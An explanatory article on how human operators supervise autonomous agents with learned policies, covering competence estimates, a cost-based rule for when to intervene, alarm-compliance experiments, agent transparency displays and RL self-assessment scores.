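# What human operators need to know about an autonomous agent's limits

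## A learned controller and the person who supervises it

An autonomous agent is software that chooses actions for a machine, such as a car, a robot or an industrial plant, without a person approving each one. Many such agents run on a learned policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation that comes from training on data or practice instead of an engineer writing it. A person, called the operator, usually remains responsible for the result. The operator may sit in the vehicle, in a control room or in another city, and has to decide when to leave the agent alone, when to step in and when to have it retrained.

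Those decisions depend on the agent's competence, meaning how likely it is to do a stated task acceptably under stated conditions. Competency information is whatever the operator has to judge this by, such as a manual, a training course, a warning tone or a memory of earlier failures. Sometimes the agent computes an estimate of its own competence, called a self-assessment. The research comes from robotics, driving and aviation, and much of it used hand-programmed planners or simulated automation instead of a learned policy, so its results do not always apply to learned controllers.

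### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a state, a description of its current situation that is typically a list of sensor readings, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers defined so that higher means better. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its internal numbers.

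Some actions cost something now and pay off later. Many RL algorithms therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward the agent can expect from a state *s* if it keeps following its policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

The reward *t* steps ahead is rₜ, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The related action-value function gives the expected future reward for taking a particular action first and then following the policy. Both functions are estimates that the agent learned from the same experience as the policy, so neither is an independent check on the policy.

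Supervision is hard because a policy is a function, and it returns an output for every input it accepts. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) notes that a deployed RL agent "will always select one action at each step", and nobody can tell why it chose that action by inspecting the network. A steering policy trained only on dry roads still returns a steering angle on ice, in the same format and just as promptly, and nothing about the angle shows that it is a guess.

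The ice is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those it met in training. More training helps only so far, because some situations are too rare to cover by trial and error. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes this point about policies trained without a simulator that can produce such situations on demand. Networks also fail in unpredictable ways. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on training agents from demonstrations, describes their behavior outside their training data as undefined and proposes a network design that spreads probability evenly over all actions when a state is unfamiliar. An engineer could read that spread as a warning, but the machine would still act, choosing its actions at random.

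### A deployed case: cooling two buildings

Large buildings are often cooled by a chiller plant, a set of machines that chill water and pump it around the building. A rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations ordinarily runs the plant. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) put an RL agent in charge of two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems.

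Every five minutes the agent received 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow and which equipment was on. Its action consisted of 12 settings. Some were target values, such as the water temperature for each chiller, and others were the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. Hand-written rules ended up choosing the number of chillers, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the learned model covered only the next 15 minutes. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

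The agent used ten networks to predict the consequences of up to 100,000 candidate actions. Its software rejected every action that broke a limit or that the networks predicted would break one. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain action to learn from it.

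Trane and the facility managers worked with the developers to set 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The agent could always obey the limits on actions, but it could obey those on sensor readings only as far as its predictions were right. The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could tell at once whether something was wrong in a situation but had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no allowed action. Others forbade settings that the ordinary program was using, and the team relaxed them.

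The ordinary program stayed in charge by default, and the agent's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the ordinary program automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated margin, or if it produced no action because of a bug or a conflict among the limits. Trane and the developers could each also shut the agent off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. These arrangements were sensible, but they gave the operator little advance notice of trouble. A breach could be detected only after it happened, and the reliability of a person's discomfort as a warning depended on what that person knew. The arrangements also relied on a working substitute that could take over the plant at any moment, which a car at speed does not have.

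The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the agent saved about 9% of energy at the university and 13% at the complex. It saved more in cool weather and at low load than in hot weather with the equipment near capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

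Early versions of the model predicted energy use with low error, but their predictions didn't depend on the actions. The ordinary program had made nearly the same choices throughout the historical data, so the network could predict well from the weather and the load alone. Such a model was useless for choosing among actions. The team found the fault by writing tests based on expert knowledge, such as how predicted energy use should change when the number of running chillers drops from two to one. A model's score on these tests then became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

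### Competence, average performance and confidence

That low prediction error was an average, and it did not measure what the agent's job depended on. Similarly, an agent's overall success rate is not a measure of its competence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competence relative to a context and to a standard that an evaluator sets. Its running example is a self-driving doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. An operator can use a claim that specifies the truck's range, payload and top speed, and the temperatures at which the roadside sensors work, whereas "it navigates city streets safely" is too broad.

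Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 runs with these results:

| Weather | Runs | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 980 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Fog | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The robot succeeds 99% of the time, and in fog it fails on two runs out of five. The overall rate is a weighted average over conditions *c*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{success}\mid c)$$

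If the operator moves the robot to a coast where half the days are foggy, its success rate drops to about 80% because foggy days now make up a larger share of the average. The policy itself hasn't changed.

Suppose the robot reports a 99% chance of success before every run and succeeds in 990 of the 1,000 runs. By the usual test its estimate is calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the event happens, but the estimate is badly wrong on a foggy morning. A second kind of confidence causes more confusion. Many policies assign a probability to each possible action, and a policy that gives 98% to "turn left" will nearly always turn left. The 98% is how strongly the policy prefers that action, not the chance that turning left will work.

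Even a very strong system can fail badly in situations it rarely encounters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to defeat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well themselves. Human experts could learn to do the same. Ordinary opponents would hardly ever produce the positions that led to these blunders, so KataGo's record against them did not reveal the weakness.

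People are poorly equipped to spot such gaps unaided. Israelsen and colleagues point out that we infer what another person can do from a small sample of what we have seen them do, and that this is unreliable for machines, which fail in ways people do not. We can rely on a person who beats a Go champion to beat a clumsy amateur, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

### Operators and their three decisions

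The word "operator" covers jobs that differ a good deal in how much the person sees and how fast they must act.

| Operator | The job | Typical intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Travels in a car with its automation switched on, and watches the road or stays ready to resume driving | Steers, brakes or switches the automation off |
| Safety driver | Rides in a test vehicle on behalf of its developer | Takes control before a mistake becomes a crash |
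| Remote assistant | Helps a driverless vehicle from a distance | Gives advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself |
| Plant operator | Oversees industrial equipment, often from a control room | Returns the plant to its ordinary controller |
| Robot supervisor | Gives tasks to one or more robots and watches their progress | Drives the robot by remote control, or aborts the task |

An intervention is any act by which the operator changes what the agent is doing. A takeover is an intervention in which the operator assumes direct control, so a remote assistant intervenes without taking over. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an online experiment built around a simple version of the robot supervisor's job. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters and could switch between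 manual and automatic control or abort the mission. The robot followed a route plan that the researchers had computed in advance from a full model of the grid, not a policy it had learned.

An operator faces three decisions in any job, and how far they trust the agent affects all three. The doughnut truck's dispatcher first decides whether to delegate the task by sending the truck out. During the run, the dispatcher may need to decide whether to intervene if a road closes. Afterwards, the dispatcher decides whether the truck needs better software or hardware, which for a learned policy often means retraining it on new data.

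Operators need different information for each decision. To delegate a task, they need a forecast of how the agent will perform in the conditions it is likely to meet, and that forecast can become outdated when conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested the effect of updating such forecasts, using an RL agent that delivered cargo in a simulation. The agent chose its destination by estimating its chance of success at each one. When the obstacles stayed in place, an agent that made the estimate once did as well as an agent that revised it on the way. When the researchers moved the obstacles mid-task, the agent that revised its estimate completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries. No human took part, so the experiment did not test how an operator would use an updated estimate.

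To judge whether retraining would help, the operator needs to know whether a failure was bad luck or part of a pattern that new data could correct. The cooling agent retrained every day on all the data collected so far, partly because the plant kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as they foul and regain it at once after cleaning, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. With frequent retraining, the operator's mental model of what the agent can and cannot do may describe a policy that is no longer running.

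### DARPA's attempt to make machines report their competence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (January 2019). The programme aimed to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and communicate it to human teammates. Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, expressed this aim as questions an operator would ask, including when to let the machine do its job and when to supervise it.

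Zhou gave the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has made fewer than 100 attempts. These numbers show hardly any trade-off between skill and experience. If each attempt counts as a single trial, one mistake in just under 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, still well below the first car's 10%. It would be more useful for a rider to ask whether those attempts took place in similarly heavy rain.

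DARPA awarded four contracts worth a total of $20.9 million to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The plan was three years of research and one year of demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA's official programme page, *CAML*, now marks the programme as complete and lists its aims but no results. The publicly known results come from the contractors.

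BAE Systems built software called MindfuL that runs alongside a learned system and compares incoming sensor data with a memory of past conditions, such as "dark" or "rain". In Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, a BAE scientist describes a live display that alerts the operator to unfamiliar surroundings, estimates performance and may recommend manual override. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results for BAE's approach in a simulated self-driving car. The software assessed an image-recognition network that estimated the distance to obstacles, not an RL policy. More than 95% of the time, it identified the conditions that governed the network's competence. Its performance estimates scored 80% for accuracy when it had to summarize over a few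 combinations of conditions, and 99% when it could use all its detail. This gap is a problem for operators because they need the summary. The paper also defines reliability as how often the system meets the operator's requirements, but gives no figure for it.

Charles River Analytics, also with CAML funding, worked on recovering an agent's strategies from its behavior alone. Its *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an agent in a toy grid world that took the shortest path on normal ground and kept well away from obstacles on slippery ground. The analysis distinguished the two strategies using only the agent's paths. Tests in a vehicle simulator and on an outdoor robot were to follow.

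The work at SRI, which DARPA also funded, is the closest of these to the problem of supervising an RL policy. Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit takes readings from a trained agent's networks as it runs, such as how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. They used these readings alone to sort 1,000 stretches of play in the video game Breakout, each ending with the loss of a life. One group of 451 stretches, which began early in the game, averaged about 12 points. Another group of 226 also began early but averaged 318. The average over all 1,000 works out to roughly 110, which is not typical of either group. The toolkit is for designers who are RL experts, and *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), an earlier paper on it, included no user study. In 2023 the SRI team was still exploring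 how to turn its measures into alerts for operators without technical training.

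## What an operator must know to decide whether to intervene

An alert helps an operator only if it can change what they do. By a simple rule from decision theory, an operator should step in when the expected loss from leaving the agent alone is greater than the expected loss from intervening. The expected loss from a mishap is the loss it would cause multiplied by its probability.

### The intervention threshold

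Suppose a warehouse robot carries loads to a truck, and an operator in a control room can take over any trip and drive the robot by remote control. Let *p* be the probability that the robot drops its load if the operator leaves it alone, and *L* the cost of a dropped load. A takeover costs *c* in the operator's time. The operator may also drop the load, with probability *q*. Taking over is worthwhile when

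$$pL > c + qL$$

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the threshold that the robot's probability of failure has to exceed:

$$p > \frac{c}{L} + q$$

If a dropped load costs $100, the operator's time costs $1 per takeover, and the operator drops 2% of loads, then a takeover costs $3 on average. Taking over is therefore worthwhile only when the agent's chance of dropping the load is above 3%.

The robot drops 1% of its loads overall. An operator who knows only this figure should never intervene, because 1% is below the threshold. However, the floor is wet on 5% of trips, and on those trips the robot drops 15% of its loads. On dry trips it drops only about 0.26%, which is what an overall rate of 1% implies:

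$$0.05 \times 0.15 + 0.95 \times 0.0026 \approx 0.01$$

Never intervening costs $1.00 per trip on average, and always intervening costs $3.00. If the operator takes over only when the floor is wet, the takeovers cost $0.15 per trip and the loads dropped on dry floors cost $0.25, for a total of $0.40.

Knowing whether the floor is wet therefore saves $0.60 per trip. The value of any competency information is likewise the amount by which it lowers the expected cost below the best the operator could do without it. If the operator knew exactly which trips would fail, the cost would fall to $0.03. Information that changes no decisions is worth nothing for this purpose, however accurate it is. For example, an engineer might like to know that the robot fails on 0.1% of dry trips in one aisle and 0.5% in another, but both rates are far below 3%, so the operator would leave the robot alone in either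 aisle.

### When ignoring an alarm is rational

An operator who cannot see the floor may have to rely on an alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds on 80% of wet trips and 10% of dry ones. In 1,000 trips it sounds 135 times, on 40 wet trips and 95 dry ones. Left alone, the robot would drop about 6.25 loads on those 135 trips, so the probability of failure given an alarm is 4.6%. This is above the threshold, so the operator should follow the alarm.

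If the alarm sounds on 20% of dry trips instead, there are 230 alarms per 1,000 trips, and the robot would drop its load on about 6.5 of those 230 trips. The probability of failure given an alarm is about 2.8%, so the operator does better to ignore it. Ignoring the alarm becomes the better choice once it sounds on more than about 18% of dry trips.

| What the operator does | Takeovers per 1,000 trips | Average cost per trip |
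|---|---|---|
| Never takes over | 0 | $1.00 |
| Always takes over | 1,000 | $3.00 |
| Takes over on wet trips only | 50 | $0.40 |
| Follows an alarm that sounds on 10% of dry trips | 135 | $0.78 |
| Follows an alarm that sounds on 20% of dry trips | 230 | $1.04 |

The difficulty arises mostly because wet floors are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. But a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself justify ignoring the alarm. When the warehouse alarm sounds on 10% of dry trips, more than 95% of alarms come on trips that the robot would have completed safely, yet the operator still does better by following the alarm.

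Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people cope with unreliable alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged faulty containers. The alarm was simulated with fixed error rates and used no learned policy. It caught 80% of faulty containers but also flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how common faulty containers were, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the true figures. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so responding to an alarm was the better choice only when it had more than about a 50% chance of being correct.

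In the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and not to others, and the other three responded to nearly all of them. Manzey and colleagues consider ignoring the alarms rational because participants could not tell true alarms from false ones, and ignoring them left more time for the other task. Responding to only some alarms resembles probability matching, in which a person who knows that 30% of alarms are correct responds to about 30% of them. That person would make the correct decision for 58% of alarms, compared with 70% for someone who ignored every alarm.

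These results depend on the payoffs, which made a missed fault no worse than a false alarm. In the warehouse, a dropped load is far worse than a takeover, so an alarm would be well worth following even if only 10% of its warnings were correct.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could spend about eight seconds checking a container before deciding. None of those with the least reliable alarms ignored nearly all of them. Most checked nearly every alarm, even when 90% were false. Checking took time from the other task. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, people still checked most alarms even though each check took nearly twice as long, but a fourth found that the amount of other work affected checking.

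The warehouse example shows that a check can be worth this effort when the alarm alone is too unreliable to act on. Suppose the operator can pay $0.50 to look through the robot's camera and see for certain whether the floor is wet. Checking after every alarm and taking over only on wet trips lowers the average cost to about $0.64, even if the alarm sounds on 20% of dry trips.

### What goes into the decision

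The rule requires the operator to know how likely the agent is to fail in the present conditions, how bad a failure would be, how much time is left, how well they would do the task themselves and how much to trust a warning. The operator often doesn't need a precise estimate of the probability of failure. On a wet floor, an estimate of 10% or 25% would lead to the same decision as the true 15%. Precision matters when the probability is close to the threshold.

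The threshold for intervening depends on how severe a failure would be. If the robot carries glassware worth $1,000 a load, the threshold falls from 3% to 2.1%, and the operator should follow even the alarm that sounds on 20% of dry trips. If it carries towels worth $10 a load, the threshold rises to 12%, and the operator should ignore both versions of the alarm, so no single setting of a yes/no alarm suits both loads.

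Weather forecasters know this as the cost-loss problem. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Responding to the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, although as many as 90% of his warnings might then be false. Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues a yes/no warning has assumed something about what the users stand to lose. Giving a probability instead leaves that judgement to the users.

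Unlike the villagers in the fable, who always save the sheep if they come in time, an operator who takes over may fail, so the threshold includes the operator's own failure rate, *q*. If a dropped load costs the same whoever drops it, the threshold cannot be lower than *q*, however expensive the load. An operator who drops 2% of loads should not take over from a robot that drops 0.26%, even if the load is worth a million dollars. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies similar reasoning to whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs, and the prior probability of a failure.

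The operator's chance of failing also depends on the time available. If the robot is already at the edge of a puddle when the operator notices, the operator might have a 15% chance of dropping the load instead of 2%. The threshold would then be 16%, and the operator should leave the robot alone even though it is on a wet floor. Ten seconds earlier, the same warning would have justified a takeover. Driving researchers have therefore measured how long people need to take over. With more time, the operator can also watch for a few seconds before deciding. At the cooling plants run by an RL agent, the ordinary program could resume control at little risk, so a mild suspicion was enough reason for operators to switch back to it.

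The reliability of a warning is hard to learn from experience alone. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reports results apparently from the same 56 students as the first alarm experiment. After 100 practice trials, participants overestimated the reliability of the alarm that was correct 10% of the time and underestimated the reliability of those that were correct 70% and 90% of the time. These estimates predicted how often participants responded to alarms, and their stated trust in the alarms did not explain this relationship.

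### The agent transparency model

Designers of operator displays often start from a different list. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, divides what a display should show about an agent into three levels. It adapts them from a theory of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next.

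- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent took into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes the agent predicts, with the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the predictions.

Chen and colleagues intend this information to help the operator decide whether to intervene. They add that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. This agrees with the intervention rule, which does not include the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can still help an operator judge whether a stated probability is right. For example, if the display shows that the robot planned its route for a dry floor but the operator can see a puddle, the operator knows the predicted chance of failure is too low.

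The two lists overlap only in part:

| What the intervention rule needs | What the transparency model offers |
|---|---|
| Probability of failure in present conditions | Likelihood of success or failure (level 3) |
| Severity of a failure | Predicted consequences (level 3), but not what they would cost |
| Time left | No separate item, though the operator may be able to infer it from the predictions |
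| The operator's own chance of failing | Nothing |
| Reliability of the warning | Uncertainty of the predictions (level 3) |

The most serious gap is the missing information about the operator's own ability, because an alert operator and a distracted one may need to make opposite decisions at the same 15% risk. The entry on reliability is also less informative than it looks, because an agent's statement of its own uncertainty may itself be wrong, and the operator needs a track record to judge it. Chen and colleagues mention a proposal to show operators an agent's past performance, which would help if the record separated wet trips from dry ones.

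Level 2 is particularly hard to provide for a learned policy because its network does not show the reasons for a choice, whereas a planner can list the constraints it applied.

Chen and colleagues expect a good transparency display to lower an operator's trust in an unreliable agent. By their standard, a display works if operators accept the agent's correct decisions and override its wrong ones.

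### Experiments on the transparency levels

Several experiments have added the levels one at a time to see what each contributes. They used simulated robots and planning aids, and none tested a policy trained by RL. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper from Chen's group, reviews three lines of this work.

One study involved a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. They understood its reasoning and predicted its future state best when the display covered all three levels, and they reported no extra workload. Adding marks to show the uncertainty of the robot's information had no further benefit. These results are about what participants knew about the robot, so they do not show whether the display would have led to better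 interventions.

In one experiment, participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw both the reason and the age of the information. When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason made them less likely to accept bad recommendations uncritically. Adding the age of the information cancelled this benefit. The age was relevant, because fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, but participants had to work out for themselves how it affected the risk. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons harmed people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

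The strongest support for the full model comes from experiments in which participants chose between plans for several unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared displays with level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three. According to the 2018 review, participants were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. Level 3 combined predictions with uncertainty information, so the experiment could not show which helped. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the two and found that performance was highest when uncertainty information was included, although participants took longer to respond. This information may have helped here, but not with the squad robot, because these participants had to choose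 a plan, and knowing which predictions were uncertain could change their choice.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), is less encouraging about intervention. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles. A simulated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. On half of the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If the adviser had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so participants could have spotted the mistake.

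The fuller display made participants faster and more likely to accept good advice, but no more likely to reject bad advice, even though the information they needed to do so was on the screen. Rejecting bad advice is the counterpart of intervening, so an operator with such a display might get better at leaving a competent agent alone but no better at catching its mistakes.

About half of the participants also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%. They accepted more advice, both good and bad, when confidence was high, and rejected more of both when it was low. Overall, they were no more accurate than participants who saw no labels.

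The threshold helps explain this. With two vehicles to choose from and equal penalties for either mistake, the adviser's choice is the better one whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Both labels indicate a likelihood above that level, so neither gives participants a reason to reject the advice unless they find an error. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to study the fuller display more closely, but they found no sign that combining the labels with that display helped. They contrast their result with an earlier study of pilots dealing with aircraft icing, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. The confidence display did help those pilots avoid following bad advice, as the rule would predict when a confidence level falls below the threshold.

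### Where the rule strains

The rule requires a value for each outcome, which people often do not know or cannot agree on. The damage from a dropped load can be measured in dollars, but a driver deciding whether to take over from a car would have to weigh a small effort against a small chance of killing someone. The person who makes the effort may also not be the one who gets hurt. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100, which not everyone would accept. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for this kind of decision.

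Alarm designers also don't know how false alarms affect people's willingness to respond. In a simple model by Roulston and Smith, users comply less often as the designer lowers the probability threshold for issuing warnings. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, an ideal user would want a warning at even a slight risk. But when compliance falls in direct proportion to the threshold, and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The result depends heavily on how quickly users lose patience, which they describe as poorly understood.

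The probabilities are hard to learn because failures are rare. Even if every trip carries an independent 1% risk, more than a third of operators will see no failure in their first 100 trips. An operator who watches the robot cross five wet floors has a 44% chance of seeing no drops, and could then reasonably conclude that water is not a problem. Showing that a condition is safe enough to ignore takes much longer. An operator would need to see about 100 trips up a ramp without a drop to be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 3%. If only one trip in 20 uses the ramp, that takes about 2,000 trips in total. Operators have no record to consult for conditions the robot has never encountered.

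Operators also do not do this arithmetic while a robot is heading for a puddle. The alarm experiments gave people exact figures and a simple scoring system, and many still matched probabilities. When participants could check before responding, many accepted a 10% chance of acting on a false alarm without checking, but hardly anyone accepted a 10% chance of missing a real fault, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

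One remedy is to do the calculation in advance and give the operator an instruction, such as "take over when the floor is wet". Some agents apply a threshold themselves and call for help when they estimate that they need it. Both approaches depend on how accurately the designer has estimated the cost of failure and the operator's skill. An instruction can also become outdated. If retraining lowers the robot's failure rate on wet floors from 15% to 2%, an operator who keeps taking over will drop as many loads as the robot would have, and will still spend $1 of working time on every wet trip.

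## How a learned controller estimates its own competence

An agent computes its self-assessment afresh, so the assessment can change when the policy or the building changes, unlike a fixed instruction such as "take over when the floor is wet". Developers derive self-assessments from values inside the agent's networks, from simulations of the upcoming task, or by comparing the present situation with past experience. These methods all estimate competence indirectly, so someone still has to compare the estimates with what actually happens.

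### Scores from inside the networks

IxDRL, the toolkit that Sequeira and Gervasio used to sort stretches of Breakout, analyzes a trained agent without changing it. A developer runs the policy many times from different starting points. At each time step, the software records the agent's observation, action and reward, along with the outputs of its networks, such as the probability of each action and the estimated value of the situation. It then converts these records into several scores, most of which run from −1 to 1. Each score uses only information available up to that time step, so the agent could also compute it while working.

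**Confidence** measures how unevenly the policy spreads its probability over the *n* available actions:

$$C = 1 - 2J, \qquad J = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s)\,\log \pi(a_i \mid s)$$

The evenness *J* is 1 when all actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain. Suppose the warehouse robot can go straight on or take a detour, and its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. *J* is then about 0.47 and the confidence score is about 0.06. If the robot had four actions, with a probability of 0.9 for one and the rest split evenly among the other three, the score would be about 0.37. Neither score is the robot's chance of success, so 0.06 does not mean that it has a 6% chance of succeeding.

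Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using low confidence to find moments when the agent should ask for guidance, or parts of the task that need more training. Their results show that low confidence can also have a harmless cause. One of their agents performed very well controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, yet its average confidence was −0.8 (by a related formula for continuous actions). Its confidence in moving the foot joint rose before each jump and was lowest in mid-air, where the policy had no strong preference because moving the foot has little effect.

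**Riskiness** is a measure of how much depends on choosing the right action. If the agent has an action-value function, the natural measure is the difference in value between the best action and the worst. For policies without one, the toolkit uses the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest actions:

$$R = 2\left[\pi(a_1 \mid s) - \pi(a_2 \mid s)\right] - 1$$

For the robot at the junction, this gives a score of 0.6. A high score could prompt an operator to watch closely, but the two versions of the score measure different things. Only the difference in value estimates how bad a mistake would be, because a policy can strongly prefer one of two harmless actions.

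**Goal conduciveness** shows whether the agent's prospects are improving. The toolkit rescales the value function so that the lowest value in the recorded runs is 0 and the highest is 1, and then measures how fast the rescaled value is changing:

$$G = \sin\left(\arctan\left(100\,\frac{dV_{[0,1]}}{dt}\right)\right)$$

The sine and arctangent convert the slope to a score between −1 and 1. If the value falls by 1% of its range in a time step, the score is about −0.71. A sudden drop could warn an operator of trouble before the task fails. However, a fall of 5% already gives −0.98, so the score barely distinguishes it from a much larger fall.

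**Incongruity** compares the value the agent estimated one step ago with what followed:

$$I = r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

The toolkit divides the result by the range of rewards in the task. Suppose the estimated value was 10, the robot then receives no reward, and the new estimate is 5. With γ at 0.9, the difference before division is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5, so the step went much worse than predicted. In a combat task built on the video game StarCraft II, incongruity was high when either side received reinforcements. An operator could treat a large positive or negative value as a sign that the task is not going as expected.

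**Stochasticity** measures how much the outcome of an action varies when the agent repeats it in the same situation. It requires an agent that has learned how uncertain its environment is. Hopper's agent, for example, learned models that predict a range of next states. Other agents learn a whole distribution of future rewards for each action instead of a single average. For an agent of this second kind, let the distribution have *K* possible values in ascending order, and let *cₖ* be the probability of getting the *k*th value or a lower one. The toolkit first computes the dispersion *D* for each action and then averages a score over the *n* actions:

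$$D = \frac{2}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(c_k,\,1-c_k), \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\left(1 - 4\left|D_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right)$$

When one value is certain, *D* is 0 and the score is −1. When all values are equally likely, *D* is about ½ and the score is close to 1. But when half the probability lies on the lowest value and half on the highest, *D* is 1 and the score returns to −1. The formula therefore gives an even chance of complete success or complete failure the same score as certainty, even though an operator would want to know about that risk.

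These scores can direct a designer to moments worth examining, but they are not the probabilities of failure that the intervention rule requires. Sequeira and Gervasio did not measure how often their agents failed at each score level, so an operator cannot tell which confidence score corresponds to, say, a 3% risk of dropping a load.

### Simulating the task in advance

Israelsen and colleagues, who devised the doughnut truck example, compare forecasts of how a task will turn out with a standard set by the user. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides an agent's self-assessment into five factors:

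| Factor | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the agent's version of the task matches what the user wants |
| Model and data validity | Whether the agent's model of the world fits what it observes |
| Solver quality | Whether its method of choosing actions is good enough for this task |
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard |
| Past experience | How earlier attempts at similar tasks turned out |

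The paper gives working formulas only for outcome assessment and solver quality. Its tests used planners that already had a model of the truck's environment, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

For outcome assessment, the software simulates the task many times and records a result *z* for each run, such as the total reward. The user sets a minimum acceptable result, *z\**. The software then calculates the average gain above this threshold, *U*, and the average shortfall below it, *L*, over all *N* runs:

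$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(z_i - z^*,\,0), \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(z^* - z_i,\,0)$$

The final score depends on the ratio of *U* to *L* and runs from −1 to 1:

$$I_O = \frac{U^k - L^k}{U^k + L^k}$$

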